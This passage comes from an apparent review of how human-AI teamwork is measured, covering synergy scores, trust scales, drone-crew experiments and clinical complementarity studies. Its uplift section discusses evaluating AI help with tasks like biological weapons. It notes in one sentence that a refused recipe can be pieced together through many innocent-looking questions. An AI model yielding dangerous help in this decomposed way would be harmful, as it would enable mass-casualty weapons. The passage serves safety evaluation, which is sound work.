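The scores so far belong to one set of cases. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, instead estimate how good each person is at working with AI, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

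Pr(right answer) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>).

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having two abilities, one when working alone and one when working with AI. Comparing raw scores can be misleading if the questions differ in difficulty. If someone has an ability of 0 alone and 1 with AI, they would get 73% of easy questions (difficulty −1) right alone and 50% of hard questions (difficulty 1) right with AI. These scores make the AI look harmful, but the same person would get only 27% of the hard questions right alone.

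The data came from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain "synergy", but they measure it against the person working alone, so it is augmentation. People who were good at the questions by themselves still did best with AI, but those who were weaker at them gained the most.

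Working well alone and working well with AI turned out to be distinct abilities, so testing people alone won't fully identify who works well with AI. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicted success with AI but not alone. Northeastern University, where Riedl works, reports that some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without including the question. Others told it that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old. Theory of mind wasn't randomly assigned, so something else may explain its link to success with AI. General effort is a less likely explanation, since it should also have helped people working alone.

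*ChatBench* turned 396 questions from a standard AI test into 7,336 conversations between users and two language models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of users working with them.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that people did not merely copy the AI, because they also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. They interpret the gain with a theory that divides the information two sources carry about an outcome into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and synergy, which is available only from the two together. Suppose a lamp is on only when two switches are in different positions. If you see one switch and I see the other, neither of us can say anything about the lamp alone, but together we can tell whether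 it is on.

This kind of synergy differs from beating both members, and a team can have it while doing worse than the AI alone. The definition is also easy to satisfy. Riedl and Rosas count knowledge that a person already had but used only after the AI prompted them, so an AI that only told people to reread the question could produce synergy. A model that failed a question alone may also succeed when a user rewords the question or asks the model to try again, so the gain on "unsolvable" questions could still come largely from the AI's answers.

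Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the method can give misleading conclusions about AI models when the set of models is small or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Riedl and Weidmann studied many people but only two models, so their study is better evidence about differences between people than between AIs.

### Uplift, and AI that does AI research

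Augmentation is sometimes a danger. An uplift study tests how much AI helps people with a task, and AI developers run such studies on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon. One group works with ordinary resources such as the internet, and another has the AI as well. Then

uplift = Pr(success with AI) − Pr(success without AI).

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that such a study really evaluates a human-AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Their argument is most convincing where a person has to do part of the work, such as handling laboratory equipment. As AI agents do more by themselves, safety evaluators also need the AI-alone score.

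A difference in percentage points can make a serious uplift look trivial. If AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the uplift is only 2 points, but among 1,000 people who try, 30 succeed instead of 10. An uplift of this size is also hard to detect, because by the usual standards a trial would need more than 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. So a small study that finds no significant uplift on a rare success gives little reassurance.

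Riedl and Rosas add that comparing people with and without AI doesn't show where the gain comes from. In the running example, a person who copied every AI answer would have an uplift of 10, close to the actual team's 12, but would add nothing to what the AI could do alone. For a dangerous task, the source of the gain probably affects the remedy. A developer can train an AI to refuse to give a complete recipe, but it is harder to block someone who works it out by asking many innocent-looking questions.

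To find out what people still contribute, researchers need to test the AI alone as a third group. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this comparison for AI research. People, AI systems, and mixed teams would do the same research tasks, and companies would report each group's score and the gaps between them. Companies could automate more of the research if AI alone did best, whereas the best score going to mixed teams would mean that people still add something.

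What people add to a mixed team depends on how they work with the AI, so Chan and his colleagues want researchers to set the rules in advance, for example that people may review the AI's output, redirect it or take over part of the task. If people mainly review the AI's work and the mixed team wins, human oversight is still improving the result. If people and AI work on separate parts without interacting, a win doesn't show whether oversight helps.

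Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing safety research with research that makes AI more capable, to see whether AI speeds up one more than the other. They rate the three-group comparison as only moderately feasible, because skilled AI researchers are expensive participants. Results from different years would also be hard to compare, because participants' skills differ between samples. If the mixed team's lead shrinks, the AI may need less help, or the newer participants may be worse at helping.

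Kulveit and his co-authors sketch a similar trial in which software developers fix real problems from open-source projects. They would split the mixed team into two groups, one where people work alongside the AI and one where they and the AI work at separate times. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial, because a tool that improves their work might leave them less able to do it themselves.

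### What the accuracy score leaves out

Scores based on accuracy don't account for the time and effort a gain takes. Suppose a doctor takes 10 minutes per case alone and 12 minutes with the AI, while the AI alone takes none of the doctor's time. Over 100 cases, the team gets 12 more right than the doctor alone but takes an extra 200 minutes, or about 17 minutes per additional right answer. It gets 2 more right than the AI alone but takes 1,200 minutes of the doctor's time, or ten hours per additional right answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer, but the yes-or-no score is 1 regardless. Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to look for efficient complementarity, a gain that justifies the time, effort and training it takes.

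An overall gain can also hide a loss for some of the people affected. Say 80 of the 100 patients are in one group and 20 in another, and the AI alone is right for 80% of each. The team might be right for 70 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. It would still beat the AI by 82 to 80, but accuracy for the smaller group would fall from 80% to 60%. Researchers can report each group separately and assign a larger loss to worse errors. The formula allows both, so this is more a problem with how people use the score than with the score itself.

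A harder problem is that the result may not hold for new cases. Suppose the team in the running example moves to another clinic, where both members are right on 59 cases, only the human on 7, only the AI on 28, and neither on 6. The human behaves as before, keeping their own answer in 8 of every 14 cases where only they are right, and adopting the AI's answer in 3 of every 4 where only the AI is right. The team now gets 59 + 4 + 21, or 84, cases right, which is higher than before. But the AI alone gets 87, so the synergy has gone. A synergy score should therefore be published with the breakdown of cases, though even that won't help if people behave differently in the new clinic.

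Ferrario and his co-authors also object that calculating the score requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does at the moment of decision. They conclude that synergy should not be a gold standard on its own, and give it a smaller role based on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. A patient can't check whether a doctor and an AI did better together on today's diagnosis than either would have alone. But if such teams have repeatedly shown synergy on this task, that record is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. The patient would also want to know whether performance held up after software updates, whether the test cases measured the right thing, and whether the doctor had suitable training.

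This is a sensible role, though synergy seems to be rather weak evidence of reliability. If an AI is right 99% of the time and the team 98%, there is no synergy, but the patient should usually accept the diagnosis. If the human is right 30% of the time, the AI 40% and the team 45%, there is synergy, but most of the team's diagnoses are wrong. Ferrario et al. acknowledge that a team can have synergy with very low accuracy. The team's accuracy matters more to the patient than whether the team beats its members. That comparison is mainly useful to the hospital, which has to decide whether to use the doctor, the AI or both.

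## How is teamwork between people and AI measured?

An accuracy score shows how well a team did, but not what to fix. If a drone crew misses a photograph, the pilot may have had too much to do, the navigator may have sent the altitude limit too late, or both may have believed a wrong reading. These problems have different remedies, so researchers also measure the process: what the members know, how hard they are working and what they tell each other during the task.

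Process measures can also reveal a weakness before it causes a failure. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 500 cases. A trial of 100 cases has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of containing no such mistake, so its score usually won't show whether people would catch one. But an experimenter can test fairly quickly whether people know when the AI is likely to go wrong.

The National Academies committee defines a measure as a scale, and a metric as a scale plus the level on it that counts as good enough. For example, the number of seconds a pilot takes to notice a fault is a measure, and it becomes a metric when a rule says it must be under ten. Most papers use the two words interchangeably.

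### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 crews of three that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each crew, one participant planned the route and another operated the camera. The pilot was a computer program in ten crews, an inexperienced person in ten and an experienced experimenter in ten.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the experiment, in which crew members communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator was supposed to brief the pilot, the pilot and photographer to agree on height and speed, and the photographer to report whether the picture was good. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

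| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Crew's efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The crews with the program did about as well on the mission score as those with a novice, since the difference of 44 points was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the program could replace a novice pilot. But these crews took longer to get a good picture at each target, and their mission scores fell between the first mission and the last. (In four missions the program stopped responding, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically.)

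Communication is a possible explanation. According to the National Academies committee, the AI in the experiment volunteered less information than a human teammate, the people gradually became less forthcoming too, and coordination suffered. The figures in Cooke and colleagues' report support the claim about the AI better than the claim about the people. Their counts of status updates cover the whole crew, so an AI pilot that sent few updates would lower them even if the people behaved normally.

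The program also handled ordinary phrasing poorly, so the researchers gave participants a template for writing to it, which a current language model wouldn't need. The template included advice to put everything about a target into one message. If only the crews with the program received the template, they may have sent fewer messages for that reason alone.

Crews with the program made about 15 status updates but only five or six inquiries about what others were doing. These counts are hard to reconcile with Cooke and colleagues' description of the crews as requesting information more than volunteering it. The change over time is more informative. Inquiries fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last in crews with a novice pilot, but stayed level in crews with the program. Cooke and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that members were learning to coordinate without asking.

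The experienced pilot followed a script for asking the right person for the right information in time. Crews with this pilot scored best in every row of the table, so an AI that prompts its teammates at the right moments might help a crew more than one that only flies well.

### Effects on talk between people

An AI can also affect conversations it takes no part in. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered five customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which had been instructed to be either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an experimenter who didn't know which version that person had used.

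Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each utterance had also come up in the person's session with ChatGPT. People who do the same task will share many words anyway, so the researchers compared this count with the overlap with words shown to a random person in the other group. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words per utterance, a statistically significant but small difference of about one extra word in every five utterances.

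In a second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams solved a puzzle over video while a recorded assistant spoke at fixed intervals. Its messages were helpful or unhelpful, and its voice sounded human or robotic. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main features, the share of mentions of that feature that used the assistant's term rose by 6 percentage points, or by 15 when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Teams also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. Yet 77% of participants did not consider it a member of the team, and most did not trust it much.

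People can be expected to discuss a hint they have just heard. The unhelpful assistant provides better evidence of unnoticed influence, because teams largely ignored its words for the main features but picked up those for minor things such as the gems and symbols.

The participants also completed a six-question survey on how much their team agreed about strategy, which is one way to measure a shared mental model. Their answers differed between versions of the assistant, but each version had only five teams, and members of the same team influence each other, so the 69 answers are not independent. Every team had an assistant, so we can't tell whether a bad one was worse than none.

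Trust questionnaires would miss these effects, and so would a study that examines only the exchanges between a person and an AI. Riedl and colleagues concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably influence people's words too, but they argue that generative AI is harder to check because its wording varies.

### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people how hard the task was. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, covers six aspects, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) note that the questionnaire is well studied but depends on people judging themselves. They also reviewed measures taken from the brain, heart, skin and eyes. These could distinguish easy tasks from demanding ones, but showed no consistent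 relationship between patterns of mental load and efficiency.

An earlier drone experiment by Cooke and colleagues shows that workload ratings can depend on what people believe about a teammate. All the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the crews that theirs was synthetic, a comparison that the virtual-reality experiment with "Alice" lacked. In the later missions, navigators and photographers in those crews reported less workload. They also liked their pilots more and gave them more suggestions. The label may have made the same work feel lighter or changed how people worked, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

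The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the operator. A drone pilot might have to give the current altitude, say whether it suits the next photograph, and estimate when the drone will reach the target. These questions test whether the pilot has perceived the situation, understood it and worked out what comes next. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's records. This is more objective than asking pilots how aware they felt, but few real tasks can stop for questions, so researchers mostly use SAGAT in simulators.

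Without interrupting the task, Cooke and colleagues introduced surprises, such as a new target, and recorded whether the crew dealt with them. The odds of success were about four times as high with an experienced pilot as with a novice. Crews with a program as pilot did not differ significantly from crews with a novice. The method tests the crew as a whole, including whether information reaches the member who has to act. But when a crew fails, the researcher still has to find out whether nobody noticed the change or someone noticed and told the wrong person.

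### Trust and mental models

Trust questionnaires can be a poor guide to how much people rely on AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports another drone experiment, in which a hidden person played the AI. Trust was related to team performance. Trust may have helped the teams do well, but doing well may also have led people to trust their teammate.

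Researchers can record trust and behaviour together to see which changes first. *CRiDiT* (2026) presents a testbed that does this at each step of a conversation with a chatbot, so a researcher can check whether trust falls after a particular error and whether behaviour follows. Repeated questions about trust might make people more careful, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a test of this. People who had to report their trust made the right final decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Over-reliance was 34.8% and 37.2%, respectively. Asking people about their trust seems to change their behaviour little, at least in that task.

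Researchers may measure a person's mental model of an AI by asking the person to think aloud, answer questions about the system or explain how it works. The most direct test is to ask people to predict what the AI will do in new cases. People who predict well understand the AI's behaviour well enough to plan around it, even if they cannot explain it.

The overall score doesn't show how well a person foresees the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a person has to predict whether it will be right on each. Someone who always answers "yes" scores 80% without predicting any of the errors. Another person predicts 15 of the 20 errors but also expects errors in 15 of the 80 cases that the AI gets right. That person also scores 80% but is far more useful as a supervisor. Researchers should therefore report separately how many errors people foresee and how many false alarms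 they raise.

### Recovery and resilience

When an AI fails or hands back control, the person may not know what it was doing. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and measure how long the person takes to recover. Suppose an autopilot fails, the pilot notices after 9 seconds, and the aircraft is stable again after 21. The recovery time is 21 seconds. It is useful to measure the time before and after the pilot notices separately, because an alarm could shorten the first 9 seconds, whereas practice in flying by hand might shorten the other 12.

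Resilience is a broader concept that covers a team's capacity to adapt to disruptions, including ones nobody planned for. Researchers can disturb a simulated task, for example by cutting a communication channel, and compare how the members interact before, during and after the disturbance. In 2022 the National Academies committee judged this work promising but at an early stage. A team may recover well from the disruptions an experimenter thought of but badly from others, so a good score on a few known faults is weak evidence of how the team will handle novel ones.

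In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies from human-computer interaction and found that even those done in real-world settings seldom assessed whether teams could adapt to different environments.

### Time to resolve uncertainty

The National Academies committee proposed two new metrics for the AI's contribution to teamwork. One is the time to resolve uncertainty: how long the AI takes to work out what is happening, what its own role should be, or what it should do under a new plan. The committee suggests dividing this by the time available:

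ratio = time to resolve uncertainty / time available.

If an AI needs 12 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft and the crew has 60 seconds to respond, the ratio of the AI's time to the available time is 0.2. At a ratio of 1, the AI would finish just as time ran out. The committee says the maximum acceptable ratio should be "much less than 1.0", which makes sense because the crew needs time to understand the AI's answer and act on it. In this example, the crew has 48 seconds left, which is not enough if it needs 50.

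The ratio accounts for timing, which developers often neglect when they judge an AI. An accurate system with a good explanation is of little use if both arrive too late. But the ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so an AI that guesses immediately would get a good score, close to zero, even if its guesses were wrong. The ratio therefore needs an accuracy score alongside it and a rule for when uncertainty counts as resolved.

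Averages can mislead here too. If the ratio is 0.1 in nine emergencies and 1.5 in the tenth, the average is only 0.24, even though the AI missed the deadline once. The share of cases above an agreed limit would be more informative. The committee didn't give an exact limit, so by its own definition the ratio is still closer to a measure than a metric.

### Over-promise rate

The committee's other proposal is the over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which the AI falls short of what was expected of it:

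over-promise rate = situations in which the AI falls short / all relevant situations.

If an AI falls short in 6 of 120 situations, its failure rate is 5%. The committee compares an ordinary watch with a smartwatch. The ordinary watch does much less, but people trust it because it tells the time, as they expect it to.

A developer can lower the rate by improving the AI or by promising less. Suppose that 20 of the 120 situations involve photographs taken at night, and that 5 of the 6 failures occur in these. If the developer then says that the AI can't be relied on at night, only one failure still counts, and the rate drops from 5% to 0.8% although the AI hasn't changed.

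This is not a flaw if the rate is used to measure whether the AI's reputation matches its performance. The committee accepts that lower expectations reduce the rate, and wants to discourage developers from overselling AI to win funding or customers. An honest warning about night photographs also helps the team, because people then know when to take over.

The over-promise rate would be a bad measure of how useful the AI is, since an AI that promises nothing has a rate of zero. A simple remedy is to also publish the share of situations in which the AI both promised to perform and did so. In the example, this share falls from 114 of 120 (95%) to 99 of 120 (82.5%), so a buyer can see that the lower over-promise rate came with fewer kept promises.

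The over-promise rate also depends on whose expectations are used. A manual may warn about night photographs while the crew, who haven't read it, still expect the AI to handle them. The crew's expectations matter more for teamwork, and a prediction test could measure them. Such a test would also detect expectations that are too low, which the over-promise rate doesn't measure. People who expect too little of an AI may reject good advice.

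### How many machines can one person manage?

Robotics researchers have a way to calculate how many robots one person can look after. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *I*, is how long the person needs to get it going again. The robot's attention demand is the share of time it takes up, and fan-out, the number of similar robots one person can manage, is the inverse:

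attention demand = *I* / (*I* + *N*)

fan-out = (*I* + *N*) / *I*.

If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, its attention demand is 10/60, or about 17%, and the fan-out is 6. While one robot works alone, the person has just enough time to attend to five others.

This is a best case, because it assumes that no two robots need help at once. The fan-out also depends on what counts as interaction. Damacharla and colleagues point out that interaction should include the time a person spends understanding the situation and deciding what to do, but that researchers have often measured only the interaction itself. If the person needs another 5 seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, *I* rises to 15 seconds and the fan-out drops to 65/15, or about 4.

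Fan-out also depends on the standard of work the manager accepts. If a manager accepts worse performance and lets each robot run for 110 seconds, the fan-out doubles from 6 to 12, even though the robots are no better. Similarly, if an AI agent writes software for 25 minutes and a person needs 5 minutes to check the result, that person can supervise six agents. Someone who only skims the results can supervise many more, but will miss more mistakes.

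### Do the measures measure what they should?

Damacharla and colleagues found no agreed set of metrics for human-machine teams, so they identified more than 100 metrics and picked ten that suited applications from healthcare to bomb disposal. Four concern the person (judgement, attention, mental effort and errors), three the machine (attention demand, current state and errors) and three the team (productive time, cohesion and how often someone intervenes).

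They required at least one objective method for each metric, and left out trust, cognitive load and fatigue partly because these lacked one. But they included mental effort, even though they discuss it together with cognitive load. They also included cohesion, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and they acknowledge that nobody had developed a standard way to measure it in human-machine teams. Their list of candidate metrics is useful, but a benchmark would need everyone to measure each metric the same way.

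Trust shows how far researchers are from that. Different studies use quite different questions:

| Source | What people rate |
|---|---|
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Competence, honesty, good intentions and willingness to depend on the AI |
| *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) | Twelve statements, including that the system is deceptive, reliable or familiar |
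| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) | Moral trust (six items) and trust in performance (four items) |
| *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) | An adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence |
| *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) | Five items of the researchers' own |

A user who considers a chatbot capable but dishonest could score high on one scale and low on another. Familiarity doesn't necessarily indicate trust, since people can distrust a system because they know it well. The first set of questions also appears under the heading "subjective reliance", although the questions are about beliefs and intentions rather than behaviour. Two studies of "trust" may disagree simply because they measured different things.

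Several groups have tried to improve measurement since 2025. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues tested an established 12-item trust scale on current AI and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. This is good evidence that the scales respond to changes in trust. But people may not act as they intend, and even an accurate trust score doesn't show whether the trust is deserved.

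In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two scales and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total. One scale measures how cooperative a partner seems, for example whether it makes its aims clear and responds to guidance. The other measures whether people feel part of a team.

In one study, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with a person, a program that followed rules drawn from human play, and a program trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the cooperativeness of the person 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the trained program 2.4. The ratings clearly separate the two programs. The smaller gap between the person and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because the students learned whether their partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaire.

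Attig and colleagues also checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a scale's questions go together. In its standardised form, with *k* questions and an average correlation *r* between them,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. The 14-question cooperativeness scale had an average alpha of 0.93, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between questions. But the three questions about the person's own contribution to the team had an alpha of only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2, so they may not measure the same thing. Alpha also rises with the number of questions, so 14 questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 would have an alpha of 0.78.

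A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Ratings of cooperativeness correlated strongly with ratings of competence (0.74 on average), so people may partly be rating how good the partner is at the task. Attig and colleagues compared their scales with other questionnaires and tested whether ratings differed between partners, but these checks don't show whether teams with higher ratings also work better together.

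Older scales for human teams often predict good results for groups but haven't been checked against a similar measure. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) notes this gap in several of the measures it recommends for a new testbed. One cohesion questionnaire assumes that the members work in the same place, which makes little sense for an AI.

Observers can be unreliable too. In the drone experiment, two experimenters rated each crew's coordination from 1 to 5 at every target. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 when they sorted messages into types such as status updates and repeated requests. Counts of specific behaviours are therefore probably more reliable for comparing teams than overall impressions of teamwork.

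Even a valid scale needs a threshold before anyone can use it to approve a system. For recovery time, the threshold can come from the task. If a drone hits the ground 15 seconds after its autopilot fails, a crew that takes 21 seconds to regain control is too slow. Trust has no fixed threshold, because the right amount depends on how reliable the AI is. An average trust rating of 6 out of 7 might be appropriate for a reliable system but dangerous for an unreliable one.

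## When can a combination beat its better member?

Suppose a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions, and the team gives their shared answer whenever they agree. The team's score can then differ from either member's only because of the questions on which they disagree. Exactly one of them is right on each of those questions, so the team's score depends on how often it sides with the one who is right.

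### How many disagreements must the team get right?

Let *b* be the share of cases that both members get right, *h* the share that only the human gets right, and *a* the share that only the AI gets right. They disagree on a share *h* + *a*. If the team settles a fraction *q* of the disagreements correctly,

team accuracy = *b* + *q*(*h* + *a*).

The AI alone scores *b* + *a*. If the AI is the stronger member, synergy therefore requires

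*q* > *a* / (*h* + *a*).

(If the human is stronger, *h* replaces *a* on top.) The ceiling is *b* + *h* + *a*, which the team reaches by settling every disagreement correctly. Three cases show how the requirement changes:

| Per 100 cases | Both right | Only human | Only AI | Neither | *q* must exceed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 70, AI 80, independent errors | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 24/38, or 63% | 94 |
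| Human 70, AI 80, more error overlap | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15/20, or 75% | 85 |
| Human 70, AI 95, independent errors | 66.5 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 28.5/32, or 89% | 98.5 |

The first row is the running example, in which the team settled 26 of 38 disagreements correctly (68%) and scored 82. In the second row, both members are as accurate as before but make more of their errors on the same cases, so the team has less to gain and must settle a larger share of its disagreements correctly to beat its better member.

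A team that settled each disagreement by coin toss would score halfway between its members. A team that always sided with the AI would meet the threshold and tie with the AI. To beat the AI, the person has to overrule it sometimes and be right more than half of those times, since each correct overruling gains a case and each wrong one loses a case. In the first row, the human is right in 14 of 38 disagreements, so someone who overruled the AI at random would be right 37% of the time. In the other two rows, the figures are 25% and 11%. The person has to choose when to overrule the AI well enough to raise that rate above 50%.

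The threshold can also be written as

1/2 + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × share of disagreements).

In the first row this is 1/2 + 10/76, again 63%. A wider gap between the members raises the threshold, and more frequent disagreement lowers it. A developer could therefore make synergy easier without making the AI more accurate, by training it to make different mistakes from the person's.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the members can disagree and both be wrong. The formula still works for a team that chooses between its members' answers, as long as it includes only the disagreements in which one member is right.

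### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues, who sort decisions into eight reliance patterns by who was right, prove similar conditions. "Human Correction" holds if final decisions that follow the human against the AI are right more often than wrong. "Algorithmic Correction" is the same condition for decisions that follow the AI against the human. A team that keeps every agreed answer has synergy exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is the more accurate member, Human Correction is enough, which means that more than half of the decisions that overrule the AI must be right.

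They checked these conditions against the seven clinical studies whose reliance patterns they had counted, five of which used a simulated AI. From the published counts we can calculate *q* and its threshold for each:

| Study | Stronger alone | Disagreements | Settled correctly | Needed for synergy | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI | 507 | 49% | 56% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | AI | 256 | 55% | 68% | no |
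| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | AI | 1,510 | 52% | 68% | no |
| Small-bowel inflammation | AI | 931 | 56% | 57% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | clinicians | 97 | 86% | 52% | yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | clinicians | 1,154 | 58% | 55% | yes |
| Large-bowel growths | clinicians | 2,572 | 69% | 58% | yes |

Synergy appeared in all three studies where the clinicians were stronger than the AI and in none of the four where the AI was stronger. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro et al. found the same pattern on average. The small-bowel study came close to synergy, which required more than 534 disagreements to be settled correctly; 520 were.

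The colitis study shows that a team can achieve synergy without appropriate reliance. When only the AI was right, clinicians rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times, which is poor reliance by any usual standard. The team still beat both members because the clinicians were right in most of the disagreements to begin with and usually kept their answers.

By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in the four studies without synergy lost more by rejecting good advice than by giving up correct answers. When only the AI was right, they overruled it in 59% to 84% of cases, including 238 of 284 in the MRI study. They kept their own correct answers 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong, more often than clinicians did in the colitis study (78%) or the large-bowel study (64%), which both had synergy. This doesn't seem to fit Campagner and colleagues' explanation for the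 four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

The clinicians in these studies seem to have deferred too little to an AI that strong. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, since a stronger AI raises the threshold even if people behave exactly as before. Showing that a stronger AI makes people less willing to correct it would require varying the AI's accuracy on the same task, which none of the seven comparisons does.

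### Confidence as a guide

A team needs some sign of which member is right, and confidence is the obvious one. Suppose the AI that scores 80 marks 60 of its 100 answers "high confidence" and gets 57 of those and 23 of the other 40 right. A person who is right 70% of the time in both groups should follow the AI when its confidence is high and otherwise keep their own answer. The pair then scores 57 + 28 = 85. If the AI expressed the same confidence every time, the best policy would be to always follow it and score 80.

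The confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones, a property psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. This differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide when to overrule it. Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, but fixing poor sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

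Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of sensitivity with 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their minds. They were shown the right answer after each of 100 rounds.

Each participant worked with one of five AIs. Li and Steyvers measured sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that confidence scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

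| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answers were right, people roughly matched its accuracy. When its confidence indicated this almost perfectly, they beat it by 12 points, although the AI was no more accurate. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than any of the three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had lower sensitivity, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would have meant picking a less helpful assistant.

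People did not make full use of the best signals. If their errors were independent of the AI's, a person who followed the fourth AI whenever it was right, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have scored 66 + 0.53 × 34, or about 84. A sensitivity of 0.99 is close to that of an AI that flags all its own mistakes, which few real systems can do. The advantage also disappears if the person is weak enough. In the worked example, a person who was right only half the time should follow the AI even when its confidence is low, because it is still right in 23 of those 40 cases.

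Li and Steyvers derived these effects from a mathematical model before running the experiment. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, they also compared the model's predictions with results from 4,000 simulated pairs, which combined people's recorded answers with those of image classifiers. Predicted and observed accuracy correlated at 0.92. Because a statistical rule made the final choice, this comparison tests the mathematics better than it tests human judgement.

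### Confidence and error overlap together

For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people label distorted photographs as one of 16 things, such as a bear or an oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same 4,800 pictures. A statistical model then combined the recorded answers, using pictures with known labels to learn how much weight to give each member's answer. On the most distorted pictures, a basic version that used only the labels was right 63.6% of the time. Adding both members' confidence raised this to 72.2%.

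The model also estimated how closely two members' scores for a label rise and fall together, beyond what the right answer explains. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. Let *s* be how clearly a member's scores separate the right label from a wrong one, in standard deviations, and let *ρ* be the correlation. If the human and the machine have equally variable scores, the strength of the pair is

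√[(*s*<sub>H</sub>² + *s*<sub>M</sub>² − 2*ρs*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − *ρ*²)].

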